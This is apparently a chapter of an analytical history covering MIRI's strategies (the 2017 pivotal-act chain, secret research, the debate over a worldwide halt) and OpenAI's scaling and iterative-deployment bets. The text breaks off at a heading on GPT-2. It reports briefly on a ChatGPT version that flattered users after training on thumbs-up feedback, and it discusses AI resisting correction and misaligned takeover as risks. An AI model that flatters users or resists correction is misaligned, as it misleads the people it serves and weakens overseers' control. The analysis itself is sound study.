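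For years afterwards, the group still expected that it might build the AI itself. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) describes a compromise between Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute and was less confident that MIRI ought to try. Their new mission statement put research, publicity and advice first, then added that MIRI would "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". In *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by Open Philanthropy, which later became a major funder of MIRI, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues said the institute had moved from strategy to technical work in large part because "no one else will" make the technical progress.

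The friendly AI of those years was meant to look after humanity's long-term future, so its builders would have had to get a great deal right. By 2017 MIRI had switched, with little public explanation, to the idea of a limited AI that performs one task and leaves the rest to people. A reader later complained that MIRI had gone from a one-step plan to one with two steps, possibly three, without saying why that was the right number. MIRI probably switched because a narrower task leaves fewer things to align, but the narrower plan also requires somebody to hand power back once the task is done.

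### The 2017 chain

In December 2017 MIRI published its view of the strategic situation along with its yearly appeal for donations. MIRI reasoned backward from a good outcome through a chain of eight links, asking at each one how it would most likely come about, until it reached something people could do at the time.

1. **Good long-run outcomes.** Humanity works out what kind of future is best and brings it about. MIRI thought nobody could yet describe that future with confidence, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one vision of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
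2. **A stable period.** To avoid deciding in haste, people need time in which no technology is about to destroy them. They could use it to improve their judgement or to solve alignment in full.
3. **An end to the acute risk period.** Stability can't begin while any of several developers might cause a catastrophe with AGI.
4. **A risk-mitigating technology.** Some new technology makes it possible to end that period.
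5. **Task-based AGI.** MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do the job. Developers would therefore use an AGI to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, just enough to end the danger.
6. **Minimal aligned AGI.** This AGI has only the capabilities that those tasks require, because each further capability is one more thing to align.
7. **A strategically adequate project.** The developers have a big enough lead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. They also understand which problems each part of their system is solving, and why the parts are safe together.
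8. **Better approaches to AGI.** Leading researchers deliberately steer towards designs that people can understand and align, because MIRI thought most designs would need years of delay to make safe afterwards.

Besides having a lead, the adequate project in the seventh link would keep its research secret, have strong security and enough resources, give alignment high priority, be committed to the common good and have "trustworthy command". MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that trustworthy command means everyone in the chain of command understands how dangerous the work is, and non-technical managers will not object if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. In 2017, MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions.

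MIRI wrote the follow-up mainly to correct two misreadings. Some readers had taken "minimal aligned AGI" to mean an AGI with as little alignment work as possible, but MIRI wanted developers to over-engineer the safety and keep the capabilities small. Others had taken the list for MIRI's own plan. MIRI explained that the list described what it would be "least surprised to see happen in the world, conditional on good outcomes". It was working on the last link, hoping to help future developers choose better designs, and was not trying to build AGI.

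A forecast of this kind can be accurate even if success is very unlikely. Suppose that each condition has an 80% chance of being met, given the ones it depends on. There are eight conditions below the final goal, counting the lead and the understanding separately, so the chance of meeting them all is about 17%. MIRI could accept odds like that because it thought the alternative was disaster. In the worked example with premises of 0.8, doing nothing was worth zero, and a long chain of premises soon made the plan worse than doing nothing. If doing nothing is instead close to the worst possible outcome, even a poor plan is an improvement.

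MIRI's case therefore depended heavily on two claims outside the chain, that the default outcome is catastrophe and that no other route is much more likely to avoid it. MIRI mentioned other paths, which it called less probable but still worth some of the world's resources, but didn't describe them. Governments hardly appear in the list, except perhaps as partners in a multinational project to build the AGI. Six years later MIRI put most of its hope in governments, so by its own later judgement it had probably dismissed the alternatives too quickly.

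The clarification that this was not MIRI's plan is fair, but MIRI's work still depended on the chain. Research on better foundations for AGI would help only if a capable developer adopted it, stayed far enough ahead of its competitors and then acted well, and no such developer existed yet.

### Research in private

MIRI's change of direction began with a new forecast. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought AGI might come sooner than they had believed. One reason was AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind that overtook the best human players without any large conceptual advance. MIRI's researchers still thought it quite possible that nobody would have built AGI by 2035, but they wanted to explore new directions and keep that work private until at least late 2017.

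MIRI also graded its public research on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). In both 2015 and 2016, it gave itself a 5 for work on how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about logic and mathematics. On error tolerance, which concerns AIs that stay safe when their designers have made mistakes, it predicted a 3 and scored a 1 in both years. Its work on specifying what an AI should value got a 1 in 2015 and a 2 in 2016. MIRI was making more progress on the most abstract problems than on those closest to making a real system behave.

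MIRI wanted to hire about ten research staff for the new programme within two years, mostly software engineers. It spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019 if the hiring succeeded. By May 2019 it had three more research staff than at the time of the appeal, and its *2018 in Review* (2019) put the most likely total for the end of the year at six to eight. MIRI (2024) gave its yearly expenses for 2019 to 2023 as between $5.4 million and $7.7 million, with the lowest figure in 2022, so it spent at least 50% more in 2019 than it had forecast. These sums were still tiny compared with the billions of dollars a year that OpenAI's leaders already thought AGI would take.

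In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, wrote that the money was for developing new foundations for building AI that would be transparent from the start. These would replace gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by adjusting its parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. He thought that systems trained in the usual way would remain too opaque to align in practice, however much anyone improved their reliability. He called the aim deconfusion, meaning reaching the point where you can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity, which baffled the best mathematicians of 1700 but is now manageable for a student because later mathematicians supplied the right concepts.

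Soares also announced that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless somebody specifically decided to release them. His main worry was that an insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would do so. He said MIRI should publish everything if alignment research were like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. This makes the answer more trustworthy but no faster to compute. But MIRI's ideas might be more like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to discovering the methods that can. In that case, publishing them might bring AGI closer.

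Soares had other reasons. MIRI's researchers reported that they flinched away from ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and few outsiders had found MIRI's earlier papers useful. But Soares also expected substantial drawbacks, and thought MIRI would suffer most of them in full. It would be harder to recruit and judge researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and outside researchers working on the same problems would benefit less.

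The policy was defensible, and more candid than OpenAI's retreat from openness. Even Bostrom, who argued for sharing safety methods, made an exception for those that reveal too much else. But secrecy kept outside critics from looking for the weak link. It also protected against a danger that would arise only if the research succeeded, and losing outside criticism made success less likely.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares saying that the research had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was flawed. Part of the trouble was that the work was moving too slowly to be useful if AGI arrived soon, which they thought possible. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the programme and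 others looked for something new.

MIRI deserves credit for announcing this within about three years of starting, instead of continuing quietly. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee speaking personally called a failed research push, apparently the last part of the same effort, "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. The employee may be right, since good bets often fail. But most of the work is still private, so nobody outside MIRI can check whether the bet was a good one, and other researchers can't easily learn which approaches to avoid.

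### Critch's case against intending a pivotal act

By 2022 Yudkowsky had become extremely pessimistic. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that he would welcome any powerful AGI that could carry out one pivotal engineering task without being almost certain to kill everyone, even if it was not provably safe and did not have perfect values. He thought existing techniques were not on course to deliver even that. He also argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous would be too weak to stop other people from building a dangerous one. His example of a strong enough act was burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI.

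Talk of this kind worried Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he reported meeting at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all the others by force. He set out their argument in three steps. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

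Critch accepted the first two steps but wanted the second to read "the world allows", because the conclusion depends on the unstated premise that the first group has to do everything alone. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible, and those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

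Critch's other objection was that the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it. A company with such a plan must hire people who will tolerate an adversarial attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions will hesitate to work with it, and colleagues will start to suspect newcomers who express doubts. If the company obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can respond. Its rivals will hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and take more risks to get the technology first. Critch did want humanity to have some means of disabling hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AGI companies to plan it.

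Critch had little evidence. By his own account, none of the leading laboratories had adopted the pivotal-act philosophy, so he had no example of one suffering the effects he predicted. The founding of OpenAI comes fairly close, though. Musk and Altman probably started it mainly because they feared a monopoly by Google's DeepMind. Whether DeepMind wanted one hardly matters for Critch's point, because the suspicion was enough to create another competitor.

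Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed an alternative in which many states and companies could each contribute part of a decisive change of course. His example was an "AI immune system", a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seemed to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that a vaguer plan only sounds less frightening. This is a good reply to the example, but it doesn't address Critch's claim about how a company's intentions affect its competitors.

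Another defender of pivotal acts argued that a laboratory that refuses to consider one may be less likely to cause a disaster itself, but may make a disaster more likely overall. The defender compared this to American regulators restricting COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the chance that a faulty test would hurt someone but led to much more harm through the lack of tests. A sceptic answered that focusing on single acts leads people to overlook gradual improvements, such as persuading more developers each year to take safety seriously. Much of the disagreement was about whether AI will change the world suddenly or gradually, as it had been between Alexander and OpenAI.

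One reader questioned an assumption that Critch and his opponents shared, that an unsafe AI would cause extinction even if a safe and more powerful one already existed. The leading project could use its AI to develop vaccines, deter attackers and help rivals reach agreements, and it might keep growing faster than the others. I think this assumption is the weakest step in the argument for a pivotal act. It requires attack to be so much easier than defence that even a large head start is not enough, as in Bostrom's case of the cheap microbe. That may be true of the technologies a superhuman AI would invent, but nobody has shown it.

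A common moral objection to the plan is that a handful of people should not decide everyone's fate. Soares (2022) agreed in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He wrote that whoever carries out the act should only remove the danger, then hand the larger questions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth. He was optimistic that they would, partly because the alignment researchers he knew took moral humility for granted. But those researchers had no such power when he observed them, and nothing in his plan would stop them if they gained it and changed their minds.

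### Wei Dai's case that the race was always a mistake

Around 2013, MIRI still hoped to create a friendly AI that would transform the world. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) argued that this plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. He was answering a defense he expected, that the plan was worth trying because nobody then knew how hard alignment would be and it might have proved easy.

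His reasons had little to do with engineering. The builders of such an AI would have to settle deep questions in ethics for themselves, and would probably overlook safety problems that are hard to see or explain. Some of them would be in a position to seize enormous power. They would also expose the whole world to a risk that most people had never agreed to. At least part of this was on record by 2013, when *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, a forum post, asked why a future team should expect complete and correct answers to such a wide range of philosophical problems, given how little encouragement past attempts offered.

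In the discussion of his 2025 post, Wei Dai said he would worry less if thousands of first-rate researchers had years or decades to examine a design, as cryptographers do with a new cipher before anyone relies on it. MIRI's plan called for speed and secrecy, so MIRI could not have offered such a review.

The best reply came from a reader who granted nearly all of these problems but said they were unavoidable, since any other project would have them too, probably in a worse form. If the careful team waited for the world to agree, the reader argued, somebody else would build the AI in the meantime. Wei Dai answered that people are biased towards seeing themselves as careful and others as reckless, so they should distrust this argument most when it favors going ahead.

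Others disputed the history, including one participant who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He or she remembered the plan as technical research, building up the field and helping key decision-makers think clearly. MIRI's 2013 mission statement supports a position between the two, since it kept the option of building the AI but only "as necessary". Wei Dai's case is strongest against the original friendly AI, which would have needed something close to a complete ethics, while an AI that performs one task needs much less. But both need outside scrutiny, and MIRI moved further from meeting that need when it made its research private in 2018.

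### From a decisive act to a worldwide halt

After the release of ChatGPT, MIRI found that policymakers and the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected. In a January 2024 strategy statement, it said it had become less hopeful about a technical solution and more hopeful about persuasion, and would now put policy and communication ahead of research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand the problem far better. Later that year, MIRI wrote that without an international effort to suspend frontier research, a catastrophe on the scale of extinction is "extremely likely".

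This partly concedes Critch's point. He had argued in 2022 that surprising demonstrations could win over outsiders, and by the end of 2023 MIRI's chief executive had attended a forum at the US Senate where the majority leader opened by asking each guest for their probability of doom. But listening to such concerns falls far short of agreeing to stop AI development, and Critch had hoped for regulation.

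MIRI still accepts the first three links of the 2017 chain. It still wants to end the acute risk period and reach a stable one, but it now proposes to do this with a treaty instead of a machine. *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if one unaligned AI is enough to destroy the world, aligning a single AI is not enough, because someone must also prevent all the unaligned ones. The pivotal act was supposed to do that, but the laboratories apparently don't plan one, so the essay concludes that only global regulation is left.

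The new strategy has clear advantages over the old one. It doesn't require anyone to align an AGI first or any company to attack its competitors, and MIRI makes its case in public, where people can object. But like the old one, it depends on a few conditions, and most of them have to hold at once.

The first claim is that smarter-than-human AI built with methods like today's would be disastrous. Part of MIRI's case is that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. *The Problem* argues that people should expect a strange mixture of subhuman and superhuman skills, followed by systems well beyond the human range. Today's models already show the uneven skills, but the prediction of disaster is untested, and testing it would risk causing the disaster.

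A halt also requires the major powers to agree and to keep their word, and a single large country could defeat it by refusing. Inspectors must be able to detect violations. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME magazine proposed an indefinite moratorium on large training runs, which are easier to find than small ones because they need so many chips. Such a ban works only while training dangerous AI takes a large number of chips. If better methods keep reducing the computing power required, governments would have to keep tightening the limit and inspecting more people.

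Finally, someone has to use the time well. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human minds first, for example by copying them into computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. That could take many decades, whereas in late 2023 the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years. If an agreement collapsed before the work was finished, the world might be no safer than it is now.

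Critics have raised several objections to the plan. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has warned that holding AI back lets computing power and better algorithms accumulate, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later. He also expects restrictions to slow the developers who care about safety the most. One MIRI staff member dissented in a note to the January 2024 statement, preferring research that would help regulators write technical standards and would influence decision-makers in the laboratories. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from technical work.

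MIRI described its policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us", but chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse. Its plan also includes a limited fallback, which the 2017 chain lacked. If governments won't agree to a halt now, MIRI wants them to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. That preparation could become useful if a serious but survivable accident changed people's minds.

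The campaign has done better at attracting attention than at changing policy. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The MIRI employee who defended the failed research called the book he and Soares published in 2025 "a slam dunk". In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A commenter on Wei Dai's post suggested that the statement might have come a year or two sooner if MIRI had taken up politics earlier.

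As of December 2026, governments have not agreed to a halt, and the leading developers continue to release stronger models. Governments that want common rules mostly talk about oversight, testing and incident reporting. MIRI expected to fail, so the lack of an agreement is only weak evidence against its reasoning. It does suggest that the hardest part of the plan is getting governments to agree, and MIRI has less control over that than it had over its own research.

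## The bet that larger models would keep improving

OpenAI's next big decision rested on the claim that AI systems would keep improving as developers made them larger and trained them with more data and computing power. People could test this claim, and it turned out to be right. Nobody has yet been able to test the central claims behind OpenAI's early openness or MIRI's pivotal act. OpenAI's leaders did not start out believing that larger models would keep improving.

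### From ideas to computers

In a February 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever ranked key ideas above large clusters of computers. He added that computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell".

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. In an update that OpenAI (2024) later published, he wrote that 95% of progress comes from running big experiments quickly. Large clusters had once been useful only for running many experiments side by side, an advantage so small that a university laboratory could compete with Google. But researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, so they could run it at 100 times the size in about the same time. In July he compared AI research to physics, where no amount of cleverness will reveal how the universe works if the particle accelerator is too small. He still listed several missing ideas, but expected people to find them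 once they had the hardware. He thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion.

Part of Sutskever's evidence was OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which got stronger with each extra day of training. That August it beat the world's best players in one-on-one matches. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, went further. He wrote in a January 2018 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* that he suspected computing power was necessary for AGI and "possibly even sufficient", since the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. In May, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the computing power behind the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, or about tenfold a year. More computing power seemed to improve performance predictably in many areas, though it sometimes just exposed the shortcomings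 of current algorithms.

By March 2019 OpenAI had set up a company that could take investors' money, and it expected to raise many billions of dollars, largely for computing. AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), an Associated Press report on the trial between Musk and Altman, describes the testimony of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. He said OpenAI had asked Microsoft for more data and computing power and promised far more powerful systems in return. Most people at Microsoft were very sceptical.

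OpenAI therefore committed to scale almost a year before it published its best evidence. The early case rested on game-playing programs, a historical trend and a lot of intuition.

### What the curves show

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, most of them trained by OpenAI on text from the web. They found that it follows a power law, which means that it falls by the same percentage every time the model or the computing power grows by the same factor:

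L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, C is the computing power used in training when developers allocate it optimally, and N₀ and C₀ are constants. A third law, with an exponent of 0.095, covers the amount of data. Each law holds only while nothing else is in short supply. For example, a huge model trained on very little text does badly.

If a developer uses ten times as much computing power, the loss falls by about 11%, to 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, times its old value. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, and the probability the model typically gives to the right token (the geometric mean, e^(−L)) would rise from 5.0% to 6.9%. Ten times as many parameters, with ample data and training, would lower the loss by 16%. Halving the loss through computing power alone would take about a million times as much computing power.

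These returns were poor but steady. The law for computing power held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. That suggested developers could make progress by spending more money, without waiting for a better design.

Calling these curves "laws" slightly overstates what they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats them as local empirical fits, because different settings can produce different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their own formulas would break down. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (one is 10^15 operations a second for a day), the law for computing power predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point, but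 warned that the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

### What Chinchilla corrected

Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how to divide computing power between model size and training data. They advised a developer with ten times as much computing power to make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Other developers largely followed this advice. They built models of up to 530 billion parameters but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

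Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computing power, each should grow about 3.2 times. They traced Kaplan and colleagues' error partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers normally reduce this rate on a schedule, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models. A model partway through a long schedule does worse than one that has finished a shorter schedule on the same data, so their measurements understated what a model could learn from a given amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues had also relied mostly on much smaller models.

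Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule by training one large model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but they trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

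This is good evidence, though it comes from only two large models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, challenged the very narrow confidence intervals on one of the three methods behind the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, but notes that developers now deliberately train small models on much more data because small models are cheaper to run.

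The correction changed how developers spent their money, but the reason for spending it still held. It also moved the point at which the scaling formulas were expected to break down, since that prediction had assumed that data would grow slowly. Chinchilla used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days of compute, close to the point where the old formulas contradicted each other, and developers have since trained better models with far more.

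### From a lower loss to billions of dollars

The argument for spending billions has four premises.

1. Loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power.
2. It will keep falling well beyond the largest models they have tried.
3. A lower loss brings useful abilities.
4. Those abilities will be worth more than the chips, electricity and data they require.

The curves supported the first premise and gave some reason to believe the second, but they did not prove the third. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and many of those are easy to predict, such as the "of" in "as a matter of fact". A model could in principle lower its loss by getting better at ordinary phrases while still failing at the hard step in a proof.

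Kaplan and colleagues saw this gap and wrote that it would be important to find out whether a lower loss "translates into improvement on relevant language tasks". They were hopeful, and compared the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth even when new technologies transform the economy. But the comparison also shows why the curves were not enough for an investor, since no one can predict from a growth rate which technologies are coming.

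GPT-3, with over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, was the first big test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and rose faster when the prompt included a few examples of the task. GPT-3 still struggled with some tasks, and OpenAI claimed only that loss correlates well with performance on many of them. Loss is still only a rough guide to benchmark scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that a multiple-choice score depends on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers listed, as well as to the right one. A developer can therefore predict the next model's loss quite accurately and still be unsure how it will score on such tests.

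### How the sceptics' case has fared

Some sceptics attacked the third premise. In a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that the metrics that improved with scale did not measure real comprehension. He was right that the laws do not guarantee further improvement, but models did gain useful abilities. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Most of these tasks involve software. Models still make things up, so Marcus's criticism of their reliability has held up better than his prediction that progress would stall.

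Other sceptics doubted that anyone could keep paying for larger models. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments growing at the pace OpenAI had reported would become unaffordable within years. CSET's *AI and Compute* raised the same doubt, though it conceded that many of the newest record-setting models owed more to size than to new concepts. The sceptics were right about the pace. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the largest training runs grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, while the old trend implied about ten doublings. Tenfold annual growth would have meant a hundred-million-fold increase by 2026. The bet survived because it required only that computing power keep growing, even if more slowly.

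A subtler objection is that larger models alone did not produce the abilities that AI had in 2026. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. It works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) describes evidence, some of it only rumour, that the earlier stage of training on text was still producing substantial gains, but it was unclear how much of those gains came from larger training runs rather than better algorithms or data.

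Better methods have also helped. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast they reduce the computing power needed for a given result, all around three- or fourfold a year. At threefold a year, six years of better methods have about the same effect as 700 times more computing power. Sutskever's 2016 emphasis on ideas therefore looks less mistaken than his 2017 emails make it seem. The broad bet on computing power held up, since reinforcement learning also uses a great deal of it, but the narrower bet that predicting text with ever larger models would be enough by itself remains unproven.

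OpenAI also misjudged the route to AGI and how quickly AI would progress. In 2017 and 2018 its leaders expected self-play, in which AIs improve by competing against one another, to be the main path to AGI, but language models superseded that plan. In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing conjecture and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing. By July 2020 only the chatbots were close. AI has since proved famous conjectures, but robotics is still not solved.

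### Why this bet was easier to test

Researchers could test the main claim cheaply before anyone risked billions on it. A model with a few million parameters costs little to train, and a curve fitted to the losses of many such models can be used to predict the loss of the next size up. For GPT-4, OpenAI used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the loss that no amount of computing power can remove. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and, shortly after the main run began, predicted its final loss with high accuracy.

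Mistakes are also easier to find when a prediction is numerical. Kaplan and colleagues gave exact advice on how to divide computing power between model size and training data, so Hoffmann and colleagues could show it was wrong by training one model with the same computing power divided differently. And because OpenAI scaled up in steps, it could have stopped after a disappointing model and lost only what it had spent so far. By contrast, no one can test on a small scale whether many AIs would restrain a dangerous one in a hard takeoff.

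Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes improvements that help only when computing power is plentiful and can hurt when it is scarce. A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models may therefore reject some of the best ones.

### Whether it was right to act on the forecast

Even if OpenAI was right about what larger models would do, it could still have been wrong to build them. In its 2018 analysis of computing power, OpenAI concluded that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and misuse at once. Someone who accepted the forecast but doubted that this work would be ready in time could have concluded that developers should slow down.

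The case for going ahead therefore depended on another premise, such as that safety research would keep up. OpenAI's leaders believed it would. In a January 2018 email proposing a "massive AI data center", Greg Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. That premise failed. Almost nine years later, developers still have only imperfect methods for aligning and monitoring their models, and nobody has found a curve that predicts how safe the next model will be.

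An early result hinted that better prediction would not be enough to make models safer. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared 25,000 passages from Chinchilla with Gopher's, the average toxicity scores were practically the same, at 0.087 and 0.081, although Chinchilla was a much better model. This shows that capability can improve without safety improving too, but it is weak evidence about the dangers that worried OpenAI's founders, which were far more serious than toxic text.

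The hardest question is what would have happened without OpenAI's bet. Kaplan and colleagues cited earlier studies that had found power laws, and Google had far more computing power than OpenAI, so somebody would probably have built very large language models anyway. But the doubts at Microsoft suggest that the case for building them was not obvious in 2019, and OpenAI's success very likely persuaded others to spend sooner. Karpathy had warned that a small laboratory publishing its research might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. Google's DeepMind improved on OpenAI's published scaling laws within about two years.

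Acting on the forecast also had safety benefits. Researchers got capable models to study earlier, and the curves gave everyone some warning of what was coming. Whether these benefits were worth the lost time depends partly on how long Google would have waited without OpenAI's example, and on whether building sooner is itself safer, as Altman later argued.

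## The argument for releasing AI in steps, and the decision to launch ChatGPT

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's practice of releasing successively stronger systems to the public so that developers and society learn step by step. OpenAI developed the argument for this approach while selling access to GPT-3, and later relied on that argument to defend ChatGPT, which it opened to everyone on 30 November 2022.

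### How OpenAI stated the argument

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) made an early version of the argument for releasing AI in steps, almost nine months before ChatGPT launched. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, worked on policy research at the company. He and his colleagues wrote that they had learned far more about safety and misuse by giving customers access to models than they could have through research alone.

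OpenAI published the fullest statement of the argument, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, in February 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. The company wrote that it wanted to avoid situations where humanity has only "one shot to get it right". The argument has four premises.

1. Developers can't foresee in the laboratory how people will use a system or what harm it will do.
2. Public use reveals the harms while AI is still weak enough for mistakes to be cheap.
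3. People, companies and governments adapt to a technology they can see and try.
4. Many small steps towards AGI are safer than one large step.

OpenAI added that it would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. It did not say what evidence would persuade it that this had happened.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the argument to a view of how AI progresses. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing ability, in which case today's systems are useful mainly for practising caution. Now it expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test", because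 people who expected a jump saw it as a setback for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn.

### What users find that testers miss

OpenAI has good evidence that laboratories fail to foresee how people will misuse a model. Before 2022, its staff had prepared for customers who would write political disinformation with GPT-3 or malware with Codex, its programming model. They caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3, many of them for other purposes, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's output because it expected propagandists to want long articles. In a pilot study, the limit had little effect on how often customers broke the rules, and the staff came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater risk.

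But the harms that surprised OpenAI were mostly the kind a company can spot in its own records. Spammers use a model often and do limited damage before someone stops them. A harm that happens only once, or builds up slowly among people who break no rules, is much harder to catch in those records. OpenAI partly accepted this in 2025, when it wrote that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises, and that it would use secure test environments to look for dangers it could not observe in the real world.

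The early lessons also came from cautious releases. OpenAI first released both GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT to small private groups, reviewed what customers wanted to build, and capped their usage. That experience supports letting some outsiders use a model, but it doesn't show that a laboratory must open a model to everyone to learn about it.

Feedback from the public can even create faults. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained on the company's podcast in 2025 that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to give answers that earn a thumbs-up, and that this can make the model flatter people if the balance is wrong. When one version became noticeably flattering, he said, a small fraction of heavy users spotted the problem and OpenAI responded quickly. Public use revealed the fault, as the argument predicts, but training on users' approval had helped to cause it.

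Mistakes stay minor only if the developer can undo them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the same podcast that OpenAI had once released models like hardware, rarely and with no way to correct them, but now released them like software, so that it could pull back whatever didn't work. OpenAI can pull back a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo its competitors' discovery that millions of people want a chatbot.

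The argument also depends on lessons from weak systems applying to strong ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. So far its mistakes have been survivable, and it has learned from some of them. Nobody has tested whether learning from mistakes will still work with an AI that could resist correction.

### The dispute over GPT-2

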